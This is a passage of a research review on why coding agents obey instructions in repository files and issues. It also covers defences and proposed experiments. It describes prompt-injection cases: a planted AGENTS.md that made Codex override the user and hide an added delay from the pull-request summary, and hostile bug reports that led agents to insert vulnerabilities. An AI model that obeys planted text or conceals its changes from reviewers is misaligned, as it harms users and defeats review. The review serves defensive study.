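The command logs show that the agents followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the file's influence, because projects that mention a tool are also the ones set up to use it. But on the same tasks, the agents also used such tools more often with a context file than without one, and they ran more tests and searched and read more files.

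Following the files did not clearly help them solve the tasks:

| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in tasks solved | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | A coding agent | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| The 12 projects | A coding agent | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| The 12 projects | The developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The increase in cost from generated files is significant, and Gloaguen and colleagues attribute it to the extra testing, exploration and reasoning that the instructions caused. In the conference version of the paper, they conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that people should include only minimal ones.

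Agents may have followed the files even though their results didn't improve. Hidden tests determined whether each task was solved. These tests check what the code does, so using the project's preferred package manager or writing a pull request title in the right format wouldn't improve an agent's score. If anything, the higher cost suggests that agents follow these files even when doing so doesn't help them solve the task.

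Whether the agents obeyed also depended on what the file asked for. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, among other combinations, and the same combination carried out only 13.3% of the attacker's instructions in RedClaw-Bench. So Claude Code seems to give CLAUDE.md enough authority to choose its tools, but usually not enough to make it do something visibly harmful. This comparison is rough because the two studies used very different tasks.

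Lulla and colleagues found the opposite effect on efficiency. They ran Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, once with and once without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time fell about 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell about 17%. They did not measure whether the code was correct, though they checked 50 results by hand to make sure Codex had made a real attempt.

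The studies may disagree partly because they used different tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, and they picked projects whose files described the code's structure and conventions. They suspect that such descriptions save the agent from having to explore. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with a context file took no fewer steps to reach the code they needed to change. Both studies show that a context file changes how an agent works, but neither settles when it saves time.

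### Loaded in advance or read on demand

If AGENTS.md gets its influence from the harness loading it automatically, the same text should have less effect when the agent has to open the file itself. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no context file. In the second, the whole file was in the system prompt for Claude Code, or before the user's request for Codex. In the third, the agent could open a set of reference pages, and a hint in its prompt told it to consult them.

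Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. The tasks came from three Python projects, and each agent tried each of its tasks three times per condition.

| Delivery | Claude Code: attempts that passed | Codex: attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file loaded in advance | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

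The method of delivery made no measurable difference to correctness. This is weak evidence that it has no effect, because Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would miss a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Khatri also examined attempts that narrowly failed and found errors in design and implementation, but no sign that a missing fact about the project caused the failures.

The most relevant result on authority comes from a single project, a compiler called opshin. Its AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file loaded in advance, and 1.67 times when it read the text on demand. It also took about a quarter less time to finish with the text.

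For opshin, the page read on demand had the same content as AGENTS.md. (For the other two projects, the reference pages were 10 and 18 times as long as the file, so the comparison changed more than how the text was delivered.) The opshin text therefore had at least as much effect when the agent opened it as when the harness loaded it, which suggests that automatic loading isn't the main source of its influence. However, the numbers come from very few tasks, one of which showed the opposite effect, and the difference was not significant. The hint in the system prompt also gave the pages delegated authority, so an AGENTS.md that the agent found without such a hint might have had less influence.

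Together, this result and the earlier one slightly strengthen the case that agents obey context files. Agents tested more when given the context files that Gloaguen and colleagues studied, many of which recommend ways to test. Claude Code ran the full test suite less often when a file included a warning that the suite was slow. If context files simply made agents more thorough, the warning should not have had this effect.

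Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because each tested a different family of agents, and tasks that are borderline for one agent can be trivial or hopeless for another. This is a sensible warning about experiments with few tasks, but it doesn't explain these two studies well. Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues as testing Claude-family agents, but three of their four combinations used OpenAI or Qwen models. The two studies also didn't disagree about correctness, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure it.

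### Instructions that expose unreviewed contributions

Two Linux projects, systemd and NetworkManager, want to identify contributions that an agent wrote and no person read, and they now rely on agents' obedience to AGENTS.md to do it. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes the instructions they added, citing the news site Phoronix and the projects' own files.

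NetworkManager maintainer Josephine Pfeiffer added a line requiring any bot that writes a commit message, merge request description or review reply to include an obscure word for a book thief. Hardly anyone would use the word when discussing networking software, so the project's automated checks search for it. systemd's rule requires an agent that changes source code to add a note to the top of the README. The note asks the contributor to delete it to confirm that they have reviewed the change. If the note is still there when the contribution arrives, probably nobody has reviewed the change.

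This second rule first appeared in a test version of systemd 262. *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the final release of 22 September 2026 includes a "canary" for AI-written contributions that lack proper human review. A Russian-language announcement, *systemd 262* (2026), confirms that the text is in AGENTS.md.

The two rules amount to a natural experiment on obedience, but one without published results so far. Churchill writes that an agent's obedience to the instruction file is the only thing about it that anyone can truly rely on, yet gives no count of contributions that carried either mark. Even a count would be hard to interpret. The share of all contributions that carry a mark, m, is

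m = a × f × (1 − r)

where a is the share that agents wrote, f is the share of those in which the agent followed the instruction, and r is the share of the resulting marks that a person removed before submitting. A low m could mean that few contributors use agents, that agents ignore the rule, or that contributors check their work. One way around this would be to look only at contributions whose authors openly say that an agent wrote them. That makes a equal to 1, and the share with a mark is then a minimum estimate of f.

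The only evidence so far is anecdotal. In October 2025 a Bitcoin Core developer, Sjors (2025), in *doc: add AGENTS.md*, proposed a file suggesting that agents name themselves in commit messages. Sjors reported that, on another project, the agent "usually picks up and follows this instruction", and added that anyone who wanted to hide the use of AI could edit the message.

An agent can also follow an instruction without achieving its purpose. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, gives the example of an agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message without checking anything, so the message only looks like the result of a check. The rule in systemd avoids this problem by leaving the confirmation to a person, although a user could presumably tell the agent to delete the note as well.

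These canaries also closely resemble injections. Someone other than the user wrote them, they call for odd actions unrelated to the code, and they benefit the project more than the person running the agent. An agent that had learned to ignore strange instructions in files would probably ignore them too. But they can still have authority, depending on what the user has asked for. Maintainers are entitled to set rules for contributions to their project, and a user who asks an agent to prepare a pull request has implicitly accepted them. Someone who only wants to modify systemd for a private machine has not accepted those rules and has no use for a new note in the README.

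### When someone else writes the file

Attackers already use AGENTS.md too, as JFrog's report of seeded repositories showed. In two other cases, the file did not come from the project.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's AI Red Team built a small project that depended on a malicious library. When the project's build ran in Codex's isolated environment, the library wrote its own AGENTS.md there. The user had asked Codex only to change a greeting, but Codex followed the planted file and added a long delay to the program instead. It also added a comment that led an automated summariser to leave the delay out of the pull request's description.

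The planted file also contained instructions to give it precedence over the user and ignore other requests. In the altered program that NVIDIA published, the greeting the user asked Codex to change is unchanged. Codex therefore put the file above the user's explicit request, although the format's published rule gives the user priority. This was a single demonstration on a mid-2025 version of Codex, with no success rate, so it doesn't show how often this would happen then or now.

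NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI replied on 19 August that the attack did not add significantly to the risk from a compromised library, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a library that can write AGENTS.md can already run code in the same environment and could tamper with the program directly. The agent still gives the attacker some extra help, because it can adapt the change to whatever code it finds and it writes the pull request that a reviewer will read.

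OpenAI's reasoning doesn't apply to the file that Forever Security found in a Downloads folder, because that attacker didn't need to be running code on the machine beforehand. The attacker only needed to get a text file with the right name into a folder where someone might start an agent.

In tests, Codex nearly always obeyed that file and Claude Code obeyed it about half the time, far more often than in RedClaw-Bench. The tests differed in too many ways to identify the cause, but the disguise probably mattered, since installing a package before starting work is the kind of thing developers ask for in AGENTS.md. An agent that follows the file on routine matters is exposed to any attack disguised as an ordinary instruction.

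### Does review make the file trustworthy?

The main argument for the format is that it puts instructions where people can see them. Pike (2026), in *Guidelines and Guardrails Belong in Git*, argues that teams should share agent instructions through the repository, as they already share code and its history. Git, the version-control program most projects use, records every change to the file. A colleague can see who added a line and object to it before the project accepts it. Nobody can do this for instructions each developer keeps in private settings. With a standard filename, reviewers also know where to look, which is easier than checking every page of documentation for text that might affect an agent.

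Keeping the file short would make review more effective. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent needs and can't find in the README, and the older systemd file had a similar rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to measure the effect of context files and maintain them like any other configuration.

But a harness can load a file that nobody has reviewed. In NVIDIA's test, the malicious AGENTS.md was untracked, meaning that Git had no record of it. The one in the Downloads folder was outside any repository. In both cases the agent gave the file the authority of project instructions because of its name and location, although it hadn't been through the review that is supposed to justify that authority.

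Review also does little to protect someone who downloads a project from a malicious owner, because the owner approves the changes. Even honest reviewers can miss an instruction that looks ordinary, as the casual readers in Kao and colleagues' README experiment did.

NVIDIA recommends limiting which configuration files agents can read and write, using security tools to protect the integrity of AGENTS.md, and setting up alerts for unexpected changes. A harness could also refuse to load the file unless Git tracks it and the user has approved that exact version. This check would probably have caught both the library's file and the one in Downloads, but it would not catch a harmful line that a maintainer wrote or accepted.

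Churchill would have agents trust AGENTS.md only as much as they trust its author. An agent working in someone else's repository could follow harmless guidance from the file, but the file could not expand the agent's permissions, because code outside the model would set them. Like CapScope's permissions, these would do little to protect against a malicious package when the task already requires installing packages.

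Projects can also rely less on the agent's obedience. Pike prefers automatic checks to written guidance wherever a project can use them. For example, a script that rejects overlong files works whether or not the agent has read a rule about file length. A project that enforced more of its conventions this way would lose less if agents became more sceptical of AGENTS.md. But the checks are still code from the repository, so a user who runs them has to trust whoever wrote them.

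## What do system prompts tell coding agents about project documentation?

System prompts for coding agents often tell the model to follow a project's conventions and to keep working until the task is done. Warnings about instructions planted in files are less common. Mistral's prompt for its own agent has one, but OpenAI's published prompts for Codex don't. The prompts are a plausible reason why agents obey planted text, but there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that removes the lines about following conventions and finishing the task, then measures how often the agent still obeys.

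### Codex's "must obey" rule

OpenAI writes separate instructions for different models and, as Bolin explains, keeps them in Codex's public repository. The GPT-5.1 prompt has the strongest wording about documentation. That wording came from a change titled *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, and Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md* reproduces the later text. For every file in its final patch, the model "must obey" any AGENTS.md whose scope includes that file. If two AGENTS.md files conflict, the more deeply nested one takes precedence, and direct instructions from the system, developer or user override both.

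This rule doesn't mention READMEs or contributing guides, and read literally, it applies only when the model changes files. Another line extends it. When the model works outside the folder where it started, it should check for further AGENTS.md files that may apply. The model receives these files as tool output, so the line appears to delegate authority to them, even if neither OpenAI nor the user has seen them.

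The prompt describes AGENTS.md as a way for humans to instruct the agent and includes no instruction to consider who wrote a particular file. In NVIDIA's test, a malicious library had written the file.

The prompt is also inconsistent about how AGENTS.md ranks. It puts the user's direct instructions above the file, but elsewhere uses the phrase "user instructions (i.e. AGENTS.md)". According to the prompt, the harness includes these files in the developer message, although Bolin describes them as user messages. A model that relied on the prompt could give a file more authority than its user-message label gives it, though nobody has shown that this happens.

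### Does the rule still apply?

The GPT-5.1 prompt was still among the files of Codex version 0.152.0, but Codex may not send it to any model. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026 and found that Codex no longer used its old prompt files. Instead, it took each model's prompt from a list covering GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which came with the program but could be updated from OpenAI's server. These prompts still covered AGENTS.md, so some version of the rule may survive. OpenAI can now reword it without releasing a new version of Codex, so reading Codex's repository isn't enough to find out what a model was told on a given day.

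Some of OpenAI's prompts never had the rule. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, which is 69 lines long compared with 332 for GPT-5.1, doesn't mention AGENTS.md. Neither does the sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, but the same guide says OpenAI trained the model to follow AGENTS.md closely. Codex also labels each file's contents as instructions, both in a heading and in the tags around them. A model could therefore treat the file as binding even if its system prompt doesn't mention it.

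OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers suggested wording for developers who build on its newer models. This isn't Codex's own prompt, but it shows what OpenAI currently recommends. The table compares it with the three prompts:

| OpenAI text | Conventions and documentation | Persistence | Warning about instructions in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 prompt | Obey AGENTS.md and match the existing code style | Keep going until the task is completely resolved, even when tool calls fail | None |
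| GPT-5-Codex prompt | None | None | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex sample prompt | Follow the project's existing patterns, naming and formatting | Finish the task in one turn where feasible, and don't end with questions unless truly blocked | None |
| GPT-6.2 suggestions | Reuse the project's existing code, and add tests if the repository requires them | Keep taking authorised steps, but stop before irreversible or destructive ones | None |

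OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends that users keep approvals and sandboxing tight by default and loosen them only for trusted repositories or specific workflows. The user, rather than the agent, has to decide whether a repository deserves trust, usually before reading much of it.

### Other agents' prompts

Google's Gemini CLI had a similar rule about conventions in 2025. The first "core mandate" in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, a copy published by simonw, is to rigorously follow existing project conventions and learn them from the surrounding code and tests.

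Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts depending on the model. The prompt for Codex models, in the version shown in opencode's *update codex prompt*, opens in almost the same words as OpenAI's. Another OpenCode prompt repeats Gemini CLI's rule about conventions and adds that the model should never assume a library is appropriate without checking that the project already uses it. Developers evidently borrow wording from one another, so finding the same line in several prompts is weak evidence that anyone has tested it.

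Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, has the clearest warning. According to Barbaste and colleagues, its prompt ranks seven sources, from highest to lowest:

1. critical instructions that nothing can override
2. the user
3. the repository's AGENTS.md
4. the user's own AGENTS.md
5. the prompt's defaults
6. skills and external tools
7. external data, which the model should treat only as data

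Barbaste and colleagues describe this as a defence against prompt injection. Oddly, though, the repository's file outranks the user's own, so a downloaded project could override preferences the user had set for every project.

Warnings can also depend on where an agent runs. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, has a prompt for running Gemini CLI in automated GitHub workflows. One of the prompt's guiding principles is to treat all external input as untrusted, which suits an agent that reads strangers' issues and comments.

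Claude Code is harder to compare because it doesn't have one fixed prompt. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists the prompt components Anthropic has documented, including project memory files, rules for particular parts of a project, and permission modes. According to the paper, the harness adds these depending on the state of the session.

Barbaste and colleagues also quote a snapshot of Claude Code's source from March 2026. Its prompt told the model not to propose changes to code it hadn't read and not to add features nobody had asked for. The second instruction could discourage an agent from doing unrelated work, but a planted setup step looks like part of the requested task.

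### What the prompts imply for the setup README

In the setup example, the system prompt lines about persistence most favour running the planted command. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 prompt tells the model to resolve blockers itself and to finish the task before coming back to the user. The GPT-5.3-Codex sample tells it to make reasonable assumptions. An agent that doubts the README's second command can skip it, which might leave the project half set up, or it can stop and ask, which these lines discourage. The lines don't authorise malware, but they give the model a reason not to act on a mild suspicion.

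OpenAI's suggested instructions for GPT-6.2 could make it either less or more likely to run the planted command. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make sure it has authorisation and to stop before doing anything irreversible or destructive. This discourages running the command, but downloading and running a program doesn't look destructive in a setup guide. OpenAI's guide also says that GPT-6.2 may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI treats this as something developers may want to correct, and suggests telling the model to take such steps itself. In the setup example, waiting would have been safer.

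The GPT-5.3-Codex sample also contains a firm instruction that if the model notices unexpected changes it didn't make, it must stop immediately and ask the user. This could help only after the planted program had run and left visible changes in the project.

If Codex's sandbox blocks network access, the planted download would need the user's approval. But the first command in the README also needs network access to install libraries, so the user may have just approved a similar request.

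If a README is external data, Mistral Vibe's rule and Flutter's principle both count against the planted command, but they count just as much against the maintainers' two commands.

Rules about conventions mostly concern how to write code, so they don't settle whether an agent should follow a command planted in a README. The rule that the user's instructions take precedence doesn't settle it either, because the user said nothing that conflicts with the command. OpenCode's rule about libraries is more useful when the planted line installs a package. But the model would check the package against the project's own files, and an attacker who can edit the README may be able to edit those too.

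The GPT-5.1 prompt would help the attacker more if the command were in AGENTS.md, because the prompt lists "instructions for how to run or test code" as an example of what belongs in that file.

### Do these lines change what agents do?

A prompt's text shows what its author wanted, but the author can be wrong about its effect. Barbaste and colleagues found a small example in OpenCode. According to the description of its editing tool, an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but the tool's code contains no such check.

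Still, prompt wording can affect behaviour. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiments, GPT-5.2 acted on far fewer unauthorised requests when given an explicit statement about approval. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.3-Codex to remove instructions to announce plans and give status updates, because these instructions can make the model stop before it finishes. Hermes, another agent, sends extra tool-use instructions to several families of models but never to Claude, and its developers' code comments cite failures they had seen in particular models. None of this shows how the "must obey" rule or the persistence lines affect agents' responses to planted instructions.

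Some evidence suggests that the system prompt isn't the main reason agents follow instructions in repository text. Barbaste and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues, who automatically improved an agent's harness and then tested which changes had helped. The gains in solving tasks came from better tools, middleware and long-term memory, not from the system prompt alone. That experiment measured success at repairing software, so its findings may not apply to obedience. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, gpt-5.6-luna obeyed some real attacks with only a short prompt describing its role, so at least some obedience doesn't require a long prompt from the agent's maker.

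Two other experiments are similar but did not vary the system prompt. Khatri changed how the agent received its context files, over 291 runs. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched security settings on and off in six harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. They ran 2,500 trials with a single model, GLM-5.2, on 23 coding tasks with misleading text or malicious resources added.

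Letting the harness approve actions automatically raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. Cutting off network access lowered it from 57.1% to 0.8%, but also lowered the agents' success at legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points. A test of prompt wording would need to keep approval and network settings fixed, because a small change in approvals could easily hide the effect of a sentence in the prompt.

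### A test of the wording

Codex would be convenient for such a test. Bolin explains that a user can name a replacement instructions file in the configuration, so a researcher could change the prompt without changing the harness. OpenAI's server would still add a system message that the researcher can't control, but it could be the same in every trial.

The agent would set up projects whose READMEs contain legitimate steps and one planted step with a harmless, recordable effect. One version of the prompt would keep both the rule about AGENTS.md and the persistence lines. Others would drop one or both, and another would add a warning about instructions in tool output. In half the projects, the planted step could be in AGENTS.md instead, since the "must obey" rule doesn't cover READMEs.

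Removing lines also shortens the prompt, which can affect the results by itself. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested whether instructions in records of earlier work were harming coding agents. Deleting the lines flagged as instructions added 0.60 successful runs per case, out of four, but deleting the same number of other lines at random added 0.48. The researchers concluded that the volume of text caused the harm. A test of system prompts should therefore replace the removed lines with neutral text of equal length.

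The researcher would have to record whether the agent follows the legitimate steps as well as the planted one. If removing the persistence lines made the agent skip both equally often, the lines were only making it more active. If it mainly skipped the planted step, or stopped to ask about it, the lines had been overriding some suspicion on the agent's part. Detecting a drop in obedience from 50% to 40% with the usual 80% power would take nearly 400 independent trials per version of the prompt, and more if the test reused the same READMEs.

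An experiment that deletes sentences about AGENTS.md from system prompts should include several models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to follow the file, so a deletion might change little in that model and a lot in one without such training. If only Codex were tested and its behavior didn't change, that could mean the wording never mattered or that training had already taught the model the same rule.

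## Does training on repository issues teach models to trust issue text?

Training on repository issues might teach models to trust issue text, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. Developers train coding models on hundreds of thousands of issue reports, nearly all of them sincere, and reward the models for code that passes a project's tests. A model can usually earn that reward by following the issue, without checking who wrote it. But models followed planted instructions before this kind of training was common, and the same reward should also teach them to check an issue's diagnosis, which could be wrong.

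### How issue-to-patch training works

Issue-to-patch training usually starts from a bug that a project has already fixed. Suppose someone reported that a program rejects 29 February, and a maintainer merged a change that corrected the code and added a test. Developers can turn this into a training task in four steps:

1. Restore the code to its state just before the fix.
2. Build an environment that can run the project's tests, and check that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code.
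3. Give the model the old code and the issue text, but not the maintainer's fix or the new test.
4. Run the tests on the model's change. The reward is 1 if the new test passes and nothing that worked before has broken, and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward.

The format comes from SWE-bench, which measures whether models can resolve real GitHub issues. Other researchers then made similar tasks for training. According to *MEnvAgent* (2026), SWE-Gym relied on manual curation, which limited its size, and SWE-smith produced tasks in bulk by inserting artificial bugs into a limited set of working projects. SWE-RL, from Meta, rewarded a model for how closely its change resembled the developer's instead of running tests.

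The training sets are now much larger. Alibaba's Qwen team built 807,693 environments from GitHub pull requests for *SWE-Universe* (2026) and used the method in training one of its models. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 further tasks, for which the team inserted bugs into existing code and generated matching issue reports.

### Why the issues are nearly always sincere

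Starting from merged fixes excludes most hostile issues, because a maintainer has already accepted a change that resolves the issue. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only merged pull requests that improve the test results without breaking anything. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also requires a repository to have more than 10 stars and at least two merged pull requests.

Quality checks make the remaining issues even more reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model developer Reflection, describes a pipeline that uses other models to judge whether each issue describes a change the model can act on, whether the tests match the issue, and whether the issue and the visible code together specify everything the tests require. A single valid negative verdict in the stricter second review removes the task. These rules are sensible, since a model can't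 learn much from a task it has no fair way to solve, but they also remove many of the reports that might have taught a model to doubt what it reads.

The issue may also carry the user's authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a sample prompt in which the system message tells the model that it will receive a GitHub issue to resolve, and the user message contains the issue. A deployed agent often fetches an issue with a tool instead, so the same kind of text arrives in a tool result, which has less authority than a user message. A model that has learned to act on text that looks like an issue may not adjust for this difference in authority.

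### The reward for following suggestions

Suppose the report about 29 February also suggests that the program should return an error message for impossible dates instead of crashing. The suggestion is sound, and the model fixes the main bug either way. Its reward then depends on whether the hidden tests cover the suggestion:

| | Model follows the suggestion | Model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check for the error message | 1 | 0 |
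| The tests don't check for it | 1 | 1 |

A model that ignores the suggestion loses reward in the first row and gains nothing in the second. If the tests cover such suggestions in a fraction k of issues, a model that always follows them gets an average reward of 1, and a model that always ignores them gets 1 − k.

GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that the textbook describes for this kind of training, compares 8 to 16 attempts at the same issue. In simplified form, each attempt i receives an advantage

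Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the group's average. (The full method also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Suppose six of eight attempts follow the suggestion and pass, while two ignore it and fail. The average is 0.75, so the six have an advantage of +0.25 and the two have −0.75, and training makes following more likely. If the tests don't cover the suggestion, all eight attempts earn 1, every advantage is zero, and nothing changes. Training never favours ignoring the suggestion.

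Suppose an attacker's issue did get into the training data, and it asked for an extra function with a security hole that no test would detect. By the same calculation, a model would earn a reward of 1 whether or not it added the function. Training on hostile issues would therefore not teach a model to resist them unless the reward also penalised the harm.

Real issues contain suggestions that help. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, labelled the contents of the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. About 19% suggested a fix in words and about 9% in code. They then took 65 detailed reports, removed one kind of information at a time, and ran an agent on each version with three models. Removing suggested fixes cut the odds of success by about 35%, and removing the bug's location as well cut them by 58%. Removing the steps to reproduce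 the bug and the expected behaviour made no significant difference.

This experiment tested models after training, and a model can't follow a suggested fix it isn't given. The experiment does show that agents use suggested fixes, so a model would probably get more reward during training by using them too.

Some training sets give the model little practice at following a reporter's suggested fix. The rules for generated issues in *SWE-Hub* (2026) allow symptoms and reproduction steps but not proposed fixes or explanations of the cause. A reflection step rejects or rewrites issues that leak the solution. A model trained only on such data would still learn to rely on the reported symptoms and meet the stated requirements, but the training would do less to teach it to adopt a reporter's proposed fix.

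### Wrong diagnoses

Sincere reporters can still be wrong. Suppose following their suggestions would break the fix in a share w of issues. A model that always follows suggestions then earns an average reward of 1 − w, so following them earns more than ignoring them only when k is greater than w. A model can do better than either rule by applying the suggestion, checking whether the bug remains, and dropping the suggestion if it does. Reward from tests could therefore teach a model to check what reporters tell it.

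Models don't always check the claims in an issue. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which SWE-agent, an open-source repair agent, accepted a reporter's wrong explanation of a bug without verifying it.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, measured how much wrong suggestions hurt. For SWE-bench Verified, they gave a model the correct fix and asked it for a plausible but wrong direction, such as the wrong file or the wrong cause. They then replaced any suggestions in the original issue with this one. All five models they tested solved fewer tasks:

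| Model | Original issue | Wrong suggestion | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | −10.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | −9.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | −10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | −16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | −20.5% |

Part of the drop may come from losing correct suggestions in the original issues. Even so, every model kept at least 79% of its original score. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to always follow the bad advice, the agents still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks, because running tests led them back to the real problem.

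Wu and colleagues also gave agents wrong suggestions in simulated customer service, where there is no test suite to run. Four of the five models, all but Claude Opus 4.8, lost a larger share of their score there than on SWE-bench Verified. If deference came mainly from training on issues, the drop should have been larger on SWE-bench's repair tasks. The two kinds of task differ in too many ways for this result to be conclusive, but it fits better with the explanation that deference comes from general training and that running tests partly corrects it.

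### Hostile bug reports

An attacker can avoid this correction by asking for something harmful that leaves the tests passing. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) gave SWE-agent 51 hostile reports. Some asked for pointless work, and others tried to make the code less secure, for example by complaining about an old security fix so that the agent would undo it. About 90% led to a patch that did what the attacker wanted. That figure includes the pointless work, so it isn't a rate of serious harm. The best filter the researchers tried on incoming reports blocked 47%.

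In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that also checked whether the real bug was fixed. They wrote five hostile versions of each of 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified, 750 in all. Every version kept the original bug report and added a requirement, written to look like routine maintenance, that would introduce a particular kind of vulnerability. An attack counted as successful only if the patch contained the working vulnerability and passed the project's tests. On average, 51.7% of the attacks succeeded.

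The last column below divides the share of patches that contained the vulnerability and passed the tests by the share that contained it at all:

| Model | Passed tests, original issues | Passed tests, hostile issues | Patch contained the vulnerability | Of those patches, passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 64% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 72% |
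| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 64% |

Patches with the vulnerability passed the tests about as often as all patches for the hostile issues, so the tests almost entirely failed to detect it. GPT-5-Mini passed more often on hostile issues than on the originals, perhaps because the added requirements also guided it toward the real repair. If these had been training tasks with reward from tests alone, the attacker's additions would have barely reduced the models' reward.

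The 51.7% overstates how well an average hostile issue would work, because Trad and colleagues kept an issue only after it had led a different model to insert the vulnerability. They also ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 issues that had fooled all three models, and 85.4% of those attacks succeeded. They suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well, but the result only weakly supports this, since they chose issues that had already fooled every other model.

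It is also unclear how much of this is trust in issues, because the models may have failed to see the harm. When Trad and colleagues gave four models guidance on what to look for and asked them to judge whether an issue was hostile, the average accuracy was 62.3%. The researchers also examined 600 attacks that got past a detector with access to both the issue and the patch. In 359 of them, the detector had mistaken the harmful request for part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. An agent with no special trust in issue text could make the same mistake.

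### Comments from a supposed maintainer

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI generally refused to run a command from an untrusted commenter when the user had asked for the maintainer's fix. But all three could be misled into taking an outsider's comment for a maintainer's, and would then run the outsider's command.

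The tool had reported the correct author, but the model misread where one comment ended and another began. Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help, because the agent's explanation also attributed the command to the maintainer.

This is evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that training makes models trust all issue text. These agents gave different weight to different authors, at least when the user's request told them to. Issue-to-patch training may still not teach models to check authorship carefully. The training examples in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* consist of a problem description, code and edits, with no mention of who wrote the description. Bruno and colleagues note that SWE-bench Verified leaves out follow-up comments, so a model given tasks in that format would rarely have to decide which of several people to believe.

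### What a direct test would need to show

The best evidence would come from testing the same model on planted instructions before and after issue-to-patch training. The nearest published work is *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), which found that training models on apparently harmless agent data could make them fail to refuse harmful tasks. Its experiments were not about issues or planted instructions.

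Training clearly affects resistance to injection, but comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training because each model went through many. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that greater capability did not by itself make them resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed more than 271,000 attack attempts from a public competition and found that resistance depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability.

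The competing explanations predict different results from a before-and-after test:

| Explanation | Harmful requests that the tests miss | Wrong diagnoses that break the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-to-patch training teaches deference | Model follows them more often | Model follows them more often |
| Instruction tuning had already taught it | Little change | Little change |
| Reward from tests teaches checking | Little change | Model follows them less often |

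Early evidence supports the second explanation. Greshake and colleagues steered Bing Chat with hidden text in 2023, before the large issue-to-patch training sets existed, so this training can't be necessary for obedience in general. It could still strengthen obedience to issues in particular, although the low attack success on bug-fixing tasks in the CIPR experiments is weak evidence against this. The third explanation is consistent with Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which test results helped agents recover. Training could also have both effects, making a model more likely to doubt diagnoses and more willing to add whatever else an issue requests.

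A test comparing a model before and after training on repository issues would need to control for skill, because a model that programs better is also better at carrying out an attacker's request. One way is to have the user make the same request directly, as Edelman and colleagues did, and see whether obedience to the planted request rises faster than obedience to the direct one. Training a second copy of the model for equally long on coding tasks without issue reports would show whether the issues themselves caused the difference.

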